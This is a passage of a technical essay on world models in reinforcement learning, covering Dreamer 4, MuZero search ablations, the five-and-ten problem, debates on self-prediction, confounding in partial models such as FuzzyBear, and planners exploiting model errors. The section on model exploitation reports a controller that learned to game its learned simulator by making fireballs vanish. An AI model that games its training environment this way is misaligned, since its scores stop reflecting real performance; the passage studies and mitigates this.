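Generating video is slow, so Dreamer 4 also had to be made faster. It is a diffusion model, which produces each frame by removing noise in several passes. A standard diffusion model with 64 passes per frame generated 0.8 frames a second on one processor. Hafner and colleagues trained theirs to need only four passes and made its network more efficient, which raised the speed to 21 frames a second, just above Minecraft's own rate of 20. Horizon Imagination, another recent method, removes noise from several future frames at once, which makes longer rollouts practical.

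Dreamer 4 practised only inside its model and learned from the same 2,541 hours of recorded play. VPT, an earlier agent, learned by imitation from 270,000 hours, about a hundred times as much. Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7 per cent, while the best version of VPT that hadn't practised in the game rarely got beyond making sticks. An experienced human takes about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so Dreamer 4 isn't yet a reliable player.

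MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, needs less new data because it reuses old games. Schrittwieser and colleagues reran the search on stored positions with the latest network, trying actions that the agent hadn't taken in the original games. After 200 million frames per Atari game, MuZero Reanalyze's median score was 731 per cent of the human level, compared with 431 per cent for the best agent without a model.

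Researchers still keep most rollouts short because errors accumulate with each step. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends short rollouts for tasks with frequent rewards and somewhat longer ones where rewards are rare.

### An answer for every sequence

Suppose the robot can turn left, turn right, go straight on or wait, and an engineer wants to compare plans of 15 steps. There are

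4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824

such plans, or about 1.07 billion. One world model can score all of them. Plans with the same beginning share their first steps, so if the model is deterministic, the complete tree takes about 1.43 billion predictions. In batches of 2,500 rollouts, as in DreamerV2, the plans would fill about 430,000 batches. That is a lot of computing for one decision, and real systems examine only a small part of the tree, but no plan is out of reach.

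The alternative is to wait for the robot's policy to produce a particular 15-step plan by itself. If ten of the steps are practically certain under the policy and each of the other five has a probability of 0.01, the plan has a probability of 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. The policy would then need about 10¹⁰ tries on average to produce it. At one try per second, this would take about 317 years, and the robot would have to start each try from the same situation. The world model scores the plan in 15 steps, the same number it needs for the policy's most likely plan.

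The comparison is a little unfair to a joint model, which predicts the agent's actions as well as its observations. A program can overwrite each predicted action with the next one in the plan and let the model predict only the observations, much as people write the start of a language model's answer and have it continue. Overwriting takes 15 steps too, so the free action input saves no computing time here. Without overwriting, drawing samples from the joint model until the plan turned up would also take about 10¹⁰ tries.

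The remaining difference is that a joint model treats the inserted actions as the agent's own, so its predictions include whatever those actions were evidence of in the training data. For example, five unusual turns in a row might suggest that something was blocking the usual route or that a different driver had taken over. A model with a free action input is meant to treat the actions as interventions rather than as evidence, though hidden causes in its training data can lead it to the same false conclusions.

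The network predicts an outcome for any action, including those the agent almost never takes. Predictions for these rare actions can be inaccurate because the training data may contain few examples of them.

### What planning adds in MuZero

Even if predicting what another action would do takes little compute, it is useful only if the predictions improve what the agent does. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) measured this in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* by removing parts of MuZero's search. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. On their scale, an untrained policy scores 0 and the complete MuZero scores 100.

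| Where MuZero used deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere; it looked one step ahead to compute training targets | 46.7 |
| Only to compute the targets that train the policy | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions while collecting training data | 66.7 |
| For both of these during training | 90.3 |
| During training and in the final test | 100 |

Most of the benefit of search therefore came during training. The policy learned from search which actions were better, and search led the agent into situations where it learned more. In the final test, search made a large difference only in small-board Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum upright. This fits Dreamer's approach, which tries hypothetical actions during training but doesn't look ahead when it acts.

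Hamrick and colleagues found that searching only two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. When they raised the number of simulations in the final test to 625 per move, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal agent's, possibly because errors in the model had accumulated.

Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search with breadth-first search, which examines every action in turn and ignores the policy's probabilities. Performance collapsed, even when they also replaced the learned dynamics with the real game, so wrong predictions of the next state can't have been the main cause. They attribute the collapse to the value estimates, which are probably less accurate after actions that the policy rarely takes. A search that examines every action will sometimes find one whose estimated value is much too high, and will choose it. In Sokoban, the agent would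 have done better to follow its policy without any search.

*Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) presents QWM, a method that searches imagined sequences to choose actions, both while collecting data and in the final test, but trains the policy and the value estimates only on real experience. On two sets of simulated robot tasks, QWM learned from less data and performed better than earlier methods. Choosing actions for data collection was also one of the two uses of search that helped MuZero most.

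### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons about its own program can go wrong when it asks about other actions, even if it has enough computing time and data. Demski and Garrabrant explain this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, so it should take the ten.

Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount it ends up with. The universe is a short program: if A = 10 then U = 10, and if A = 5 then U = 5. The agent is also a program. It knows its own code and the universe's code, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form

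(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y),

with x and y each equal to 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks like a sensible way to choose, but if the search is long enough, the agent takes the five.

The trouble starts with the arrow. In logic, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true whenever A isn't 10, because an if-statement with a false first half counts as true. The argument also needs Löb's theorem, which concerns what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Now let P be the statement

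(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0).

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent's search will eventually find it.
2. The proof gives x = 5 and y = 0, so the agent takes the five.
3. The universe then pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent hasn't taken the ten, so "A = 10" is false and the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this, because steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs.
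6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the five because it has proved that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, and that statement is true only because the agent takes the five. The reasoning is circular but valid, and thinking for longer doesn't help.

A free action input blocks the argument at step 2. The world model is now a function f of the action, with f(5) = 5 and f(10) = 10, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. The agent's program isn't part of f, so nothing in the model implies that the agent will take the five. "A = 10" is now an instruction to put 10 into the function rather than a statement that could be false, and the function returns 10 whatever the agent goes on to do.

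To write the world as a function f of the agent's action, the designer first has to cut the agent's program out of the original universe and put an input in its place. This is easy when the program appears once. But suppose two robots with the same program approach a narrow aisle from opposite ends. If one asks what would happen if it went in, should the designer replace the choice of that robot or of both? The other robot might stay out if the designer replaces only one choice, but the robots meet in the middle if the designer replaces both. A learned world model usually replaces one because engineers recorded the data from one robot's motors, which doesn't show that replacing one is right. Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted the agent's choice, raises the same difficulty.

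If one can prove that an agent will do A, it is unclear how to reason about what would happen if it did B. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of logical counterfactuals and list it among the open problems of decision theory. Most theories of counterfactuals don't cover it, because they describe situations that could have occurred, and this one contradicts a provable fact. A free action input avoids the problem by leaving the fact that the agent will do A out of the model. It doesn't explain how an agent that knows it is part of the world should reason about actions it won't take.

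A world model's mistakes can also keep the robot from collecting the data that would correct them. If the model wrongly predicts that the right-hand aisle is always blocked, the robot will never turn right, so its data will never include a trip through that aisle. To fix this, the robot has to try the aisle occasionally despite the prediction.

### Can agents assign probabilities to their own acts?

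A world model with a free action input contains no probability that the agent will take a particular action, such as turning left. Some philosophers think this is right, at least from the agent's own point of view, because you can't rationally have probabilities for what you will do while you are deciding what to do. Their slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Wlodek Rabinowicz separates two versions of the claim. The weak thesis is that people don't assign a probability of zero or one to any option they are choosing between, and the strong thesis is that they don't assign the options any probabilities at all.

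Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong thesis in 1977 with an argument about betting. People often define someone's probability for an event by the bets that person would accept. If you think rain is 70 per cent likely, for example, you will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Suppose instead that the bet is on your own act. You slightly prefer white wine to red, but would switch for a gain of more than 4 dollars. A ticket that costs 10 dollars and pays 15 if you order red is worth buying, because you would order red and gain 5. If the ticket costs 4 and pays 6, you would gain only 2, so you decline. The ratio of price to prize is two-thirds in both cases, yet you accept one bet and reject the other. Your choice depends on the gain, so Spohn concluded that no betting ratio could serve as your probability of ordering red.

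Isaac Levi reached the same conclusion with a different argument. Suppose you prefer white wine to red and could buy a ticket that pays a dollar if you order white. You can guarantee that you win by ordering it, so you should be willing to pay up to a dollar for the ticket. This means your probability of ordering white is one and your probability of ordering red is zero. But Levi held that an act you are certain you won't do isn't an option for you. Only the best options would then be left, and the rules of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi argued that avoiding this requires giving up probabilities for the acts you are choosing between.

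Rabinowicz finds a gap in each argument. Spohn's argument assumes you are certain that you will order red once you have bought the ticket. That amounts to being certain of your own rationality, which the weak thesis doesn't allow. Levi's argument shows that you would accept the bet together with the act, but a probability depends on whether you would accept the bet by itself. Rabinowicz compares this to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is happy to pull out and accelerate but wouldn't want to accelerate without being sure of pulling out. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), adds that rational people needn't be certain that they will choose rationally. Even if they are, they may need time to work out which option is best, and until then they can give the other options some probability.

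Pearl defends a related view by distinguishing acts from actions. An act is behaviour seen from outside, which observers can predict and use as evidence about its causes. An action is an option seen from inside by an agent who is still considering it, and Pearl holds that it can neither be predicted nor serve as evidence. The philosopher Huw Price interprets Pearl as saying that evidence about the choice exists but that the person choosing should ignore it. Price goes further and says that no such evidence exists from that person's point of view. Hájek disagrees with both and argues that you often have better evidence about your choice than an onlooker does. You know what you have ordered before, and you may notice a slight inclination towards the red that no one else can detect.

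The strong thesis also has awkward consequences for other beliefs. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, knowing that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't assign a probability to going to Iraq, he can't assign one to her worrying either. These probabilities would also vanish when he started deliberating and come back when he finished, although he had learned nothing new at either point.

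One can accept these objections and still keep probabilities out of the choice itself. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi's reply to Rabinowicz, maintains that probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation. James Joyce, who defends such probabilities, agrees that they must not affect how good an option looks. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes him as saying that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". But he thinks it is enough to leave an act's probability out of the calculation of its value, without banning such probabilities altogether. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) distinguishes predicting your own action, which depends on evidence of what is likely, from deciding, which depends on your reasons for acting.

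World models don't need the strong thesis. Rabinowicz points out that someone can have probabilities for the outcomes of each act without having any for the acts themselves, and the family p(o′ | h, a) has this form. He also shows how easily the missing probabilities can be recovered. In the warehouse example, the aisle is clear with a probability of 90 per cent under "left" and 60 per cent under "right". Suppose a second model, which infers the action from the result, gives "left" a probability of about 82 per cent after a clear aisle and 43 per cent after a blocked one. Neither model contains the robot's policy, but only one policy fits all four numbers, and under it the robot turns left 75 per cent of the time.

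MuZero's design is close to Joyce's position, because its dynamics function doesn't use the probabilities that MuZero assigns to its own moves. Those probabilities do guide the search, and Hamrick and colleagues showed how badly the agent can play without that guidance. So they have a use in deliberation, at least if MuZero's search counts as deliberation. Levi could answer that an ideally rational agent would see the best move at once and not need to search. But as Hájek says of this kind of reply, such an agent wouldn't need to deliberate either.

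## When do the hidden reasons behind past actions mislead the model?

The action is a free input only when someone uses a world model. In the recordings the model learned from, a policy or a person chose each action, usually because of something they had observed. If the model doesn't receive that observation, it learns to use the action as a clue to what was observed. An engineer who later feeds in the same action hasn't made that observation, so the model bases its prediction on a false clue.

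For example, suppose the warehouse driver could hear forklifts and turned right only when the right-hand aisle sounded quiet. Right turns in the log would then nearly always lead to a clear aisle. A model trained on this log without the sound will predict a clear aisle for "right" even when a program sends the robot right at random.

### FuzzyBear

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in partial models, which neither predict nor receive everything the policy saw when it acted. MuZero's model is partial because its dynamics function receives actions but no observations after the first step of a rollout.

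The paper's example is a small game called FuzzyBear. The agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then hugs it or runs away. Hugging a teddy pays 1, hugging a grizzly pays −0.5, and running pays 0. The partial model has to predict the reward from the starting point and the two actions alone, without the kind of bear as an input.

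Suppose that in the past the agent hugged 90 per cent of teddies and 10 per cent of grizzlies. Write b for the bear, a for the second action and π for the behaviour policy. With unlimited data, the model learns the ordinary conditional distribution of the reward r,

p(r | visit, a) = Σ_b p(b | visit, a) p(r | b, a),

and Bayes' rule gives the first factor in the sum:

p(b | visit, a) = p(b | visit) π(a | b) / Σ_b′ p(b′ | visit) π(a | b′).

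For a hug, the probability of a teddy is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

so the model predicts an average reward of

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

The behaviour policy π affects this prediction even though the question was only about visiting and hugging. An agent that decides in advance to hug whatever it meets needs the interventional distribution, which doesn't contain π:

p(r | do(visit), do(hug)) = Σ_b p(b | visit) p(r | b, hug).

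Its average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25, because deciding to hug doesn't make the bear more likely to be a teddy.

A second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, lets the agent stay at home for a reward of 0.6. Staying home is the best choice, because even an agent that hugs every teddy and runs from every grizzly averages only 0.5 in the forest. But a planner using the partial model compares 0.85 with 0.6 and sends the agent into the forest.

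The error grows as the past behaviour improves. If the agent responded correctly to each kind of bear with probability q, the model predicts a reward of 1.5q − 0.5 for a hug. This is correct at q = 0.5, where the agent acts at random. Once q passes about 0.73, the prediction exceeds the reward for staying at home. Rezende and colleagues mention a medical version, in which a model learns that leaving hospital makes people healthier. Doctors discharge patients who have recovered, so a model that isn't given data on the patients' condition would find this pattern in the records.

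*Planning from Pixels Using Inverse Dynamics Models* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2020) gives an extreme case. In Simon Says, players must obey only the commands that begin with "Simon says". If a model learns from a player who always wins, every recorded sequence of moves ends in a win, so the model predicts a win for each one. Someone who repeats one of these sequences in a new game without listening to the commands will usually lose.

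Collecting more logs of the same kind doesn't correct errors caused by a confounder. Yu proves that, with a confounder, two environments can produce identical logs and still respond differently to an intervention, even if the behaviour policy takes every action some of the time. These errors differ from those caused by a lack of data, such as a model ignoring the action, which *AnyGoal* describes. Yu also constructs a family of two-action environments in which any method that learns only from logs must choose badly in at least one environment. In each of these environments, a single informative trial of an action can be enough to choose perfectly.

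### Recording the intended action

Random behaviour would remove the error, but an agent that acts at random needs an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. Rezende and colleagues instead give the model a variable z, and the agent's internal state can influence its action only through z. Given z, the action therefore provides no further information about the bear. In Pearl's terminology, z blocks the backdoor path between the action and the outcome.

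Many agents already compute such a variable. To explore, they replace their chosen action with a random one in a small fraction of steps. The variable z can be the intended action, before any replacement, while a is the action the agent takes. The model learns how likely each intention is and what follows from each pair of intention and action. The backdoor adjustment then averages over the intentions:

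p(r | do(a)) = Σ_z p(z) p(r | z, a).

In FuzzyBear, let the figures of 90 and 10 per cent describe the agent's intentions. It then intends to hug on half of its visits. On those visits the bear is a teddy with probability 0.9, so a hug pays 0.85 on average. On the other half, it intends to run and the bear is a teddy with probability 0.1. A hug then pays 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.35, which the model can learn from the few visits on which exploration turned "run" into "hug". The average is

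0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25,

which is the correct value of a hug decided in advance.

The intended action also lets a planner consider policies that respond to the bear. Hugging when the agent intends to hug and running otherwise is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. This equals the value of the past behaviour in the forest, leaving exploration aside, and is less than the 0.6 for staying at home. Rezende and colleagues call a model causally correct for a set of interventions if it stays accurate after any of them. Here the interventions are changes of policy.

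The following table gives the results of the same calculation for four kinds of past behaviour, assuming that exploration is too rare to affect the averages but frequent enough for the model to learn from.

| Past behaviour in the forest | What it earned | Best forest plan, partial model | Best forest plan, model with intended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugs all teddies and no grizzlies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
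| Hugs 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.425 |
| Hugs half of each | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hugs 10% of teddies and 90% of grizzlies | −0.175 | 0 | 0.425 |

In the last row, the agent's intentions are usually wrong, so the planner can earn 0.425 by doing the opposite. The partial model doesn't capture this. It has learned that hugs usually go badly, so the best plan it finds is to run every time.

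The model with the intended action can only test policies that depend on the starting point, the earlier actions and z. For example, it can't find the perfect policy from the data of the agent in the second row, because the intended action doesn't fully identify the bear. A richer z, such as the probability the policy gave to each action or the agent's entire internal state, lets the model test more policies but is harder to predict.

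The method also needs exploration, because every action must sometimes follow every intention. Exploration helps the partial model much less. If an otherwise perfect agent acts at random on one step in ten, the partial model still predicts 0.925 for a hug.

### Tests with bears, ghosts and a maze

Rezende and colleagues generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and computed exactly what each kind of model would learn from each policy's data. Under the partial model, the best plan had an unrealistically high value when the policy was good, and the model did little to help improve a bad policy. Under the model with the intended action, the best plan's value was always at least as high as the behaviour policy's, and the agent could always achieve that value in the real game. In AvoidFuzzyBear, the best plan under this model was to stay at home, whichever policy had produced the data.

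They also trained networks on AvoidFuzzyBear. In one experiment, the agent that collected the data went into the forest half the time and responded correctly to the bear with probability 0.9, as in the worked example. A new policy was then trained only inside the model. With the partial model, the new policy earned less than 0.6 in the real game, although the model predicted more than 0.6. When the model also included the intended action, the policy earned the full 0.6, as the model predicted.

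MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man in which the ghosts move partly at random, was a harder test. All the models learned from games played by the same trained policy, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the comparison. The partial model led to visibly lower scores under two kinds of tree search. A MuZero-style search using the model with the intended action found a much better policy than the one that had produced the data.

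The last test used a 3D T-shaped maze with food placed at random on the left or the right. Rezende and colleagues showed each model three frames that didn't reveal where the food was, then fed in the actions of a trained agent. That agent turned towards the food, so its turn revealed the location. The partial model generated food too often. The corrected model, which used the policy's action probabilities as z, generated food about half the time, which is correct if the turn is chosen without seeing the food. As the agent's policy became almost deterministic later in training, the corrected model also began to generate food too often. Rezende and colleagues say a constant amount of exploration can prevent this.

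### MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero did surprisingly well in these random environments, even with a partial model. Rezende and colleagues examined its search trees and found several features that limit the effect of the error. The value estimate after the first action is correct, because the model has the same information about the starting point as the policy had. In the worked example, this estimate is 0.425 for visiting the forest, which makes the search less likely to explore the forest further. The error appears only after the second action, when the estimate for a hug rises to 0.85.

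MuZero averages its estimates from all the positions examined along a branch, so the correct early estimate loses its influence only after many simulations. The policy's probabilities also steer the search away from the forest unless visiting it is the most likely action. MuZero therefore had less trouble when fewer than half of the bears were teddies. These features limit the damage in a short search, but the model's prediction for a hug is still wrong.

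This problem doesn't arise in chess or Go. The current position and the moves that follow determine every later position, so a move can't reveal anything that the model couldn't already compute. In FuzzyBear, MuZero's deterministic dynamics function produces the same internal state after "visit" whether the bear is a teddy or a grizzly, so the next action is the model's only information about which bear it is.

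Dreamer avoids this with its sampled codes. In some rollouts the code after "visit" represents a teddy, and in others a grizzly. The model predicts a reward of −0.5 for a hug in a grizzly rollout, and forcing a hug in every rollout gives an average of 0.25. Rezende and colleagues didn't test Dreamer, but they list the agent's entire internal state as one possible choice of z. Dreamer's actor reads only the memory and the code, and the model has both, so together they can serve as z.

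This reasoning assumes that the codes keep everything the policy used when it acted. An older actor could still confound the stored data if it used a detail that the current codes leave out. The risk is greater with recordings of people, like those Dreamer 4 used to learn Minecraft, because a player may react to a sound or remember a cave that has dropped out of the model's memory.

Sampling also takes more computation. According to Rezende and colleagues, models that generate every observation remain correct under any new policy, but they are slow and their rollouts vary widely because they also reproduce irrelevant details. Deterministic partial models are fast, and adding the intended action keeps most of that speed because the model generates only one small variable per step.

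### When the bias vanishes

The bias vanishes if the model receives everything the policy used, or if the actions were random. World Models, for example, used recordings of random actions for training. A model that receives only some of the policy's information can still be right about the policy that produced its data. In the worked example, the model predicts 0.85 when the agent hugs, which it does on half of its visits, and 0 when it runs, which it does on the rest. The average of 0.425 is correct, although the prediction for a forced hug is wrong.

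Paster and colleagues designed their agent, GLAMOR, so that its actions would have no hidden reasons. While collecting data, it makes a plan from the first image and a goal, then follows it, except for some random actions, without reacting to what happens. They say this may hurt training in some unpredictable environments, but they found the effect negligible in their tests on Atari games and simulated control tasks. GLAMOR reached goals at least as often as two earlier methods in 17 of 21 tasks.

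In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss when logs can be used to determine the effect of an intervention. In simulators and many tabletop robot experiments, the log contains all the information the controller had and the exact actions it took, so the ordinary conditional distribution equals the interventional one for actions that the data cover. They argue that such complete logs are less common than recent papers suggest. Videos of people don't include recorded actions or everything the person knew, so they generally can't be used to determine the effect of an intervention. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring the effect directly by returning the real system to the same state and trying different actions.

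### A prize or a frog

In FuzzyBear, the mistake arises when the network learns from the data. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence can make a similar mistake even when every probability in its model is correct. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The model describes an expert who knows which box holds the prize and always opens it.

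Let θ be the number of the box with the prize and a the number of the box that someone opens. For an observer who watches the expert, the choice reveals θ, and the chance of a prize is

P(prize | a) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ | a) = 1.

Now suppose an agent uses the model to imitate the expert but doesn't know θ. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random. If it then conditions on its own choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it has found the prize. It would be equally certain if it had picked the other box. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves the probability of θ unchanged:

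P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) P(θ) = 1/2.

To make this correction, the agent has to know that θ influenced the expert's choice. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, intervening to open a box would also guarantee the prize. The joint probabilities of θ and a are the same in both cases, so the agent can't determine from them which calculation to use.

The mistake does more harm when the agent chooses repeatedly. Ortega and colleagues use a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in the model picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent that doesn't know which arm is best imitates this expert for 20 rounds.

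Suppose the agent tries arm 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely if arm 3 isn't the best, so it should count against that arm. But the expert would be six times as likely to choose arm 3 if it were the best. An agent that conditions on its own choice multiplies the two factors and gets 6 × 1/3 = 2, so its probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 1/5 to 1/3 even though the attempt failed. If the agent treats the choice as an intervention, only the loss counts and the probability falls to 1/13.

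Ortega and colleagues show three runs of each method, with arm 1 as the best. Of the three agents that conditioned on their choices, one played arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won 5 times, one kept returning to arm 2, and one settled on arm 1. All three agents that treated their choices as interventions tried several arms and were playing arm 1 by the end. Total winnings differed less. The conditioning agents won 27 times in 60 rounds and the intervening agents won 32 times, partly because the intervening agents gave up some payouts while trying other arms. Three runs are only an illustration, but the factor of 2 explains why the conditioning agents repeated bad choices.

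The standard world model avoids self-delusion by treating actions as indexes, but only if the distributions it has learned are interventional, meaning that they describe what happens when the agent sets the action itself. A network that has learned P(prize | a) from the expert's games will predict a prize for either box, however the agent uses the network. The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's action depended on the hidden θ, and nobody can remove it after training because the network has merged it with everything else.

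Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training to what they call counterfactual teaching. Their agent predicts the expert's action, takes its own action and continues from there. The expert, who knows θ, then reveals what it would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the agent gave to that action. This requires an expert who can respond to the agent's mistakes, and they describe learning the same behaviour from recordings alone as an open problem. Self-delusion decreases when the observations reveal θ quickly, and they expect it to be negligible in many such settings. It still matters for universal agents that condition on their own actions.

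### Latent actions that contain the background

Models that learn from unlabelled video have another source of confounding. As with Genie, the action codes an encoder infers may also describe changes in the background or camera movement. A robot's motors can't produce those changes, so a model trained with them in its action input will follow real commands badly.

In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested DreamDojo, a robot world model pretrained on videos of people. They gave its encoder the same frame twice. Nothing had moved, so the action code should have been close to zero, but its median size was 0.527. Codes from the same video also resembled each other even when the actions differed. When they commanded zero movement in the complete world model, the robot in the generated video kept moving.

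Their method, CD-LAM, retrains the encoder with three changes to the loss:

- Errors in reconstructing the body and the objects it handles cost more than errors in the background.
- Codes for the same kind of action, such as pouring or opening, move closer together, and codes for different kinds move apart. This uses rough verb labels but no recorded motor commands.
- Two identical frames have to produce a code near zero.

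Wei and colleagues then trained the world model on the new codes. Finally, they trained a small network to translate real robot commands into codes and adapted the world model to accept them. The median code for identical frames fell to 0.043.

The table shows how well models with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters follow actions. It gives the average error, in pixels, between the paths of moving objects in the generated and real videos.

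| Test | DreamDojo, 2B | CD-LAM, 2B | DreamDojo, 14B | CD-LAM, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent actions inferred from the video | 34.00 | 19.63 | 40.29 | 29.87 |
| Recorded robot commands | 12.63 | 8.24 | 11.11 | 7.73 |
| Command of zero movement | 10.71 | 5.03 | 9.36 | 2.18 |
| Commands taken from another video | 24.36 | 22.55 | 24.82 | 21.11 |

The last two tests are interventions, since they keep the first image and replace the action. CD-LAM removed much of the unwanted movement under a zero command but improved only slightly on commands from another video. Cleaner codes also didn't always improve control. In a separate comparison, removing the losses that calibrate the codes, including the one for identical frames, made the codes far more sensitive to camera shifts but reduced the error in following robot commands from 17.23 to 16.10.

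Retraining the encoder on one hour of video gave the 2B model about 80 per cent of the improvement it got from 1,000 hours. The new codes also helped to pretrain a robot-control policy called X-VLA. On 12 tasks in scenes with random changes, its success rate was 33.8 per cent with the new codes and 28.8 per cent with DreamDojo's. On LIBERO, an easier set of tasks, the rates were 96.3 and 95.7 per cent, both below the original X-VLA's 98.05 per cent.

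CD-LAM addresses what the code contains, not why the person acted. Suppose someone in a video reaches for a pan only once it has stopped sizzling. Even if the code described only the reach, the reach would still be a clue in silent video that the pan is cool. A model trained on such videos could predict that a robot can safely grab the pan at any time.

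## How far can imagined actions stray from what the agent usually does?

A complete log rules out confounding, but it doesn't make a world model accurate for every action. Suppose the warehouse log includes everything that influenced the robot's choices, and that the robot turned left at the junction 9,990 times and right 10 times. The training loss sums prediction errors over all recorded steps, so an error about right turns adds about a thousandth as much to the loss as the same error about left turns. Ten trips are also too few to show how often the right-hand aisle is blocked. If the robot had never turned right there, the loss wouldn't depend on the prediction for "right".

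A policy's support in a given situation is the set of actions it has a nonzero chance of taking there. For actions outside the behaviour policy's support, the model has to generalise from other situations. If the policy never turns right at a certain junction, for example, the model has to predict that turn from right turns at other junctions. A traditional simulator calculates an unusual turn from the same laws of motion as a common one. But *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 200 papers, concludes that current world models learn the distribution of visual patterns in their training data, not physical laws.

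### Why planners find the errors

A planner picks the plan with the highest predicted value, so it tends to pick plans that the model overrates. Suppose ten unfamiliar plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages 1.54. With a thousand plans it averages 3.24, so a more thorough search makes the overestimate larger. If the planner also considers a familiar plan that is worth 1, and the model estimates its value correctly, the planner will choose one of the ten worthless plans instead about 82 per cent of the time.

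Researchers call this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of learning inside a model. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered it in a shooting game where the controller had to dodge fireballs. In early experiments, the controller learned two tricks that don't exist in the real game. It moved in a way that stopped the monsters in the generated game from shooting at all during some rollouts, and when a fireball did begin to form, the controller's movements could make it disappear.

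Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller reads the memory vector of M, the network that generates the game. This is like giving a player access to a game engine's internal memory. Training can find movements that push that memory into favourable states. A controller that survives for a long time also reaches situations that are rare in M's training data, where M's predictions are less reliable.

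To fix this, they adjusted M's temperature, which controls how random its samples are. At a low temperature, M nearly always generates the most likely future, and raising the temperature makes unlikely futures more common. The table shows how many steps controllers trained at different temperatures survived. Each game stops after 2,100 steps, and an agent that acts at random survives for 210 on average.

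| Temperature | Generated game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller nearly always survives to the end of the generated game but does worse than random play in the real one. M is part of the cause. In M's mixture, a monster shooting is a separate, less likely future, and at this temperature M fails to generate fireballs whatever the agent does. The result at 1.00 is better evidence of exploitation, because M is sampling from the distribution it learned and the controller still survives 277 steps longer in the generated game than in the real one. Raising the temperature to 1.15 makes M's errors harder to exploit. At 1.30, the generated game becomes too hard to learn much from, although the controller's scores in the real game vary less.

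Better models don't remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real environment ranks them the other way round. The paper proves that if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the environment does, or all policies have the same value in either the model or the environment. Restricting the comparison to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent this.

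Small mistakes in the ranking may not matter, so the paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and the environment can disagree about two policies by more than ε in each direction. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the model's largest error in the next-state probabilities for any state and action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The safe horizon in steps is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

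With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends the horizon to 101. Since δ is the largest error for any action, one untried action can raise δ close to 1 and reduce the horizon to about 2, however accurate the model is for other actions. This is a worst case, and the error won't affect an agent that never considers the untried action.

### MuZero's model and unlikely actions

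In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how MuZero's accuracy changes as actions become less typical of the agent. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic and the agents could observe each environment's full state, so the errors that arose in FuzzyBear couldn't occur.

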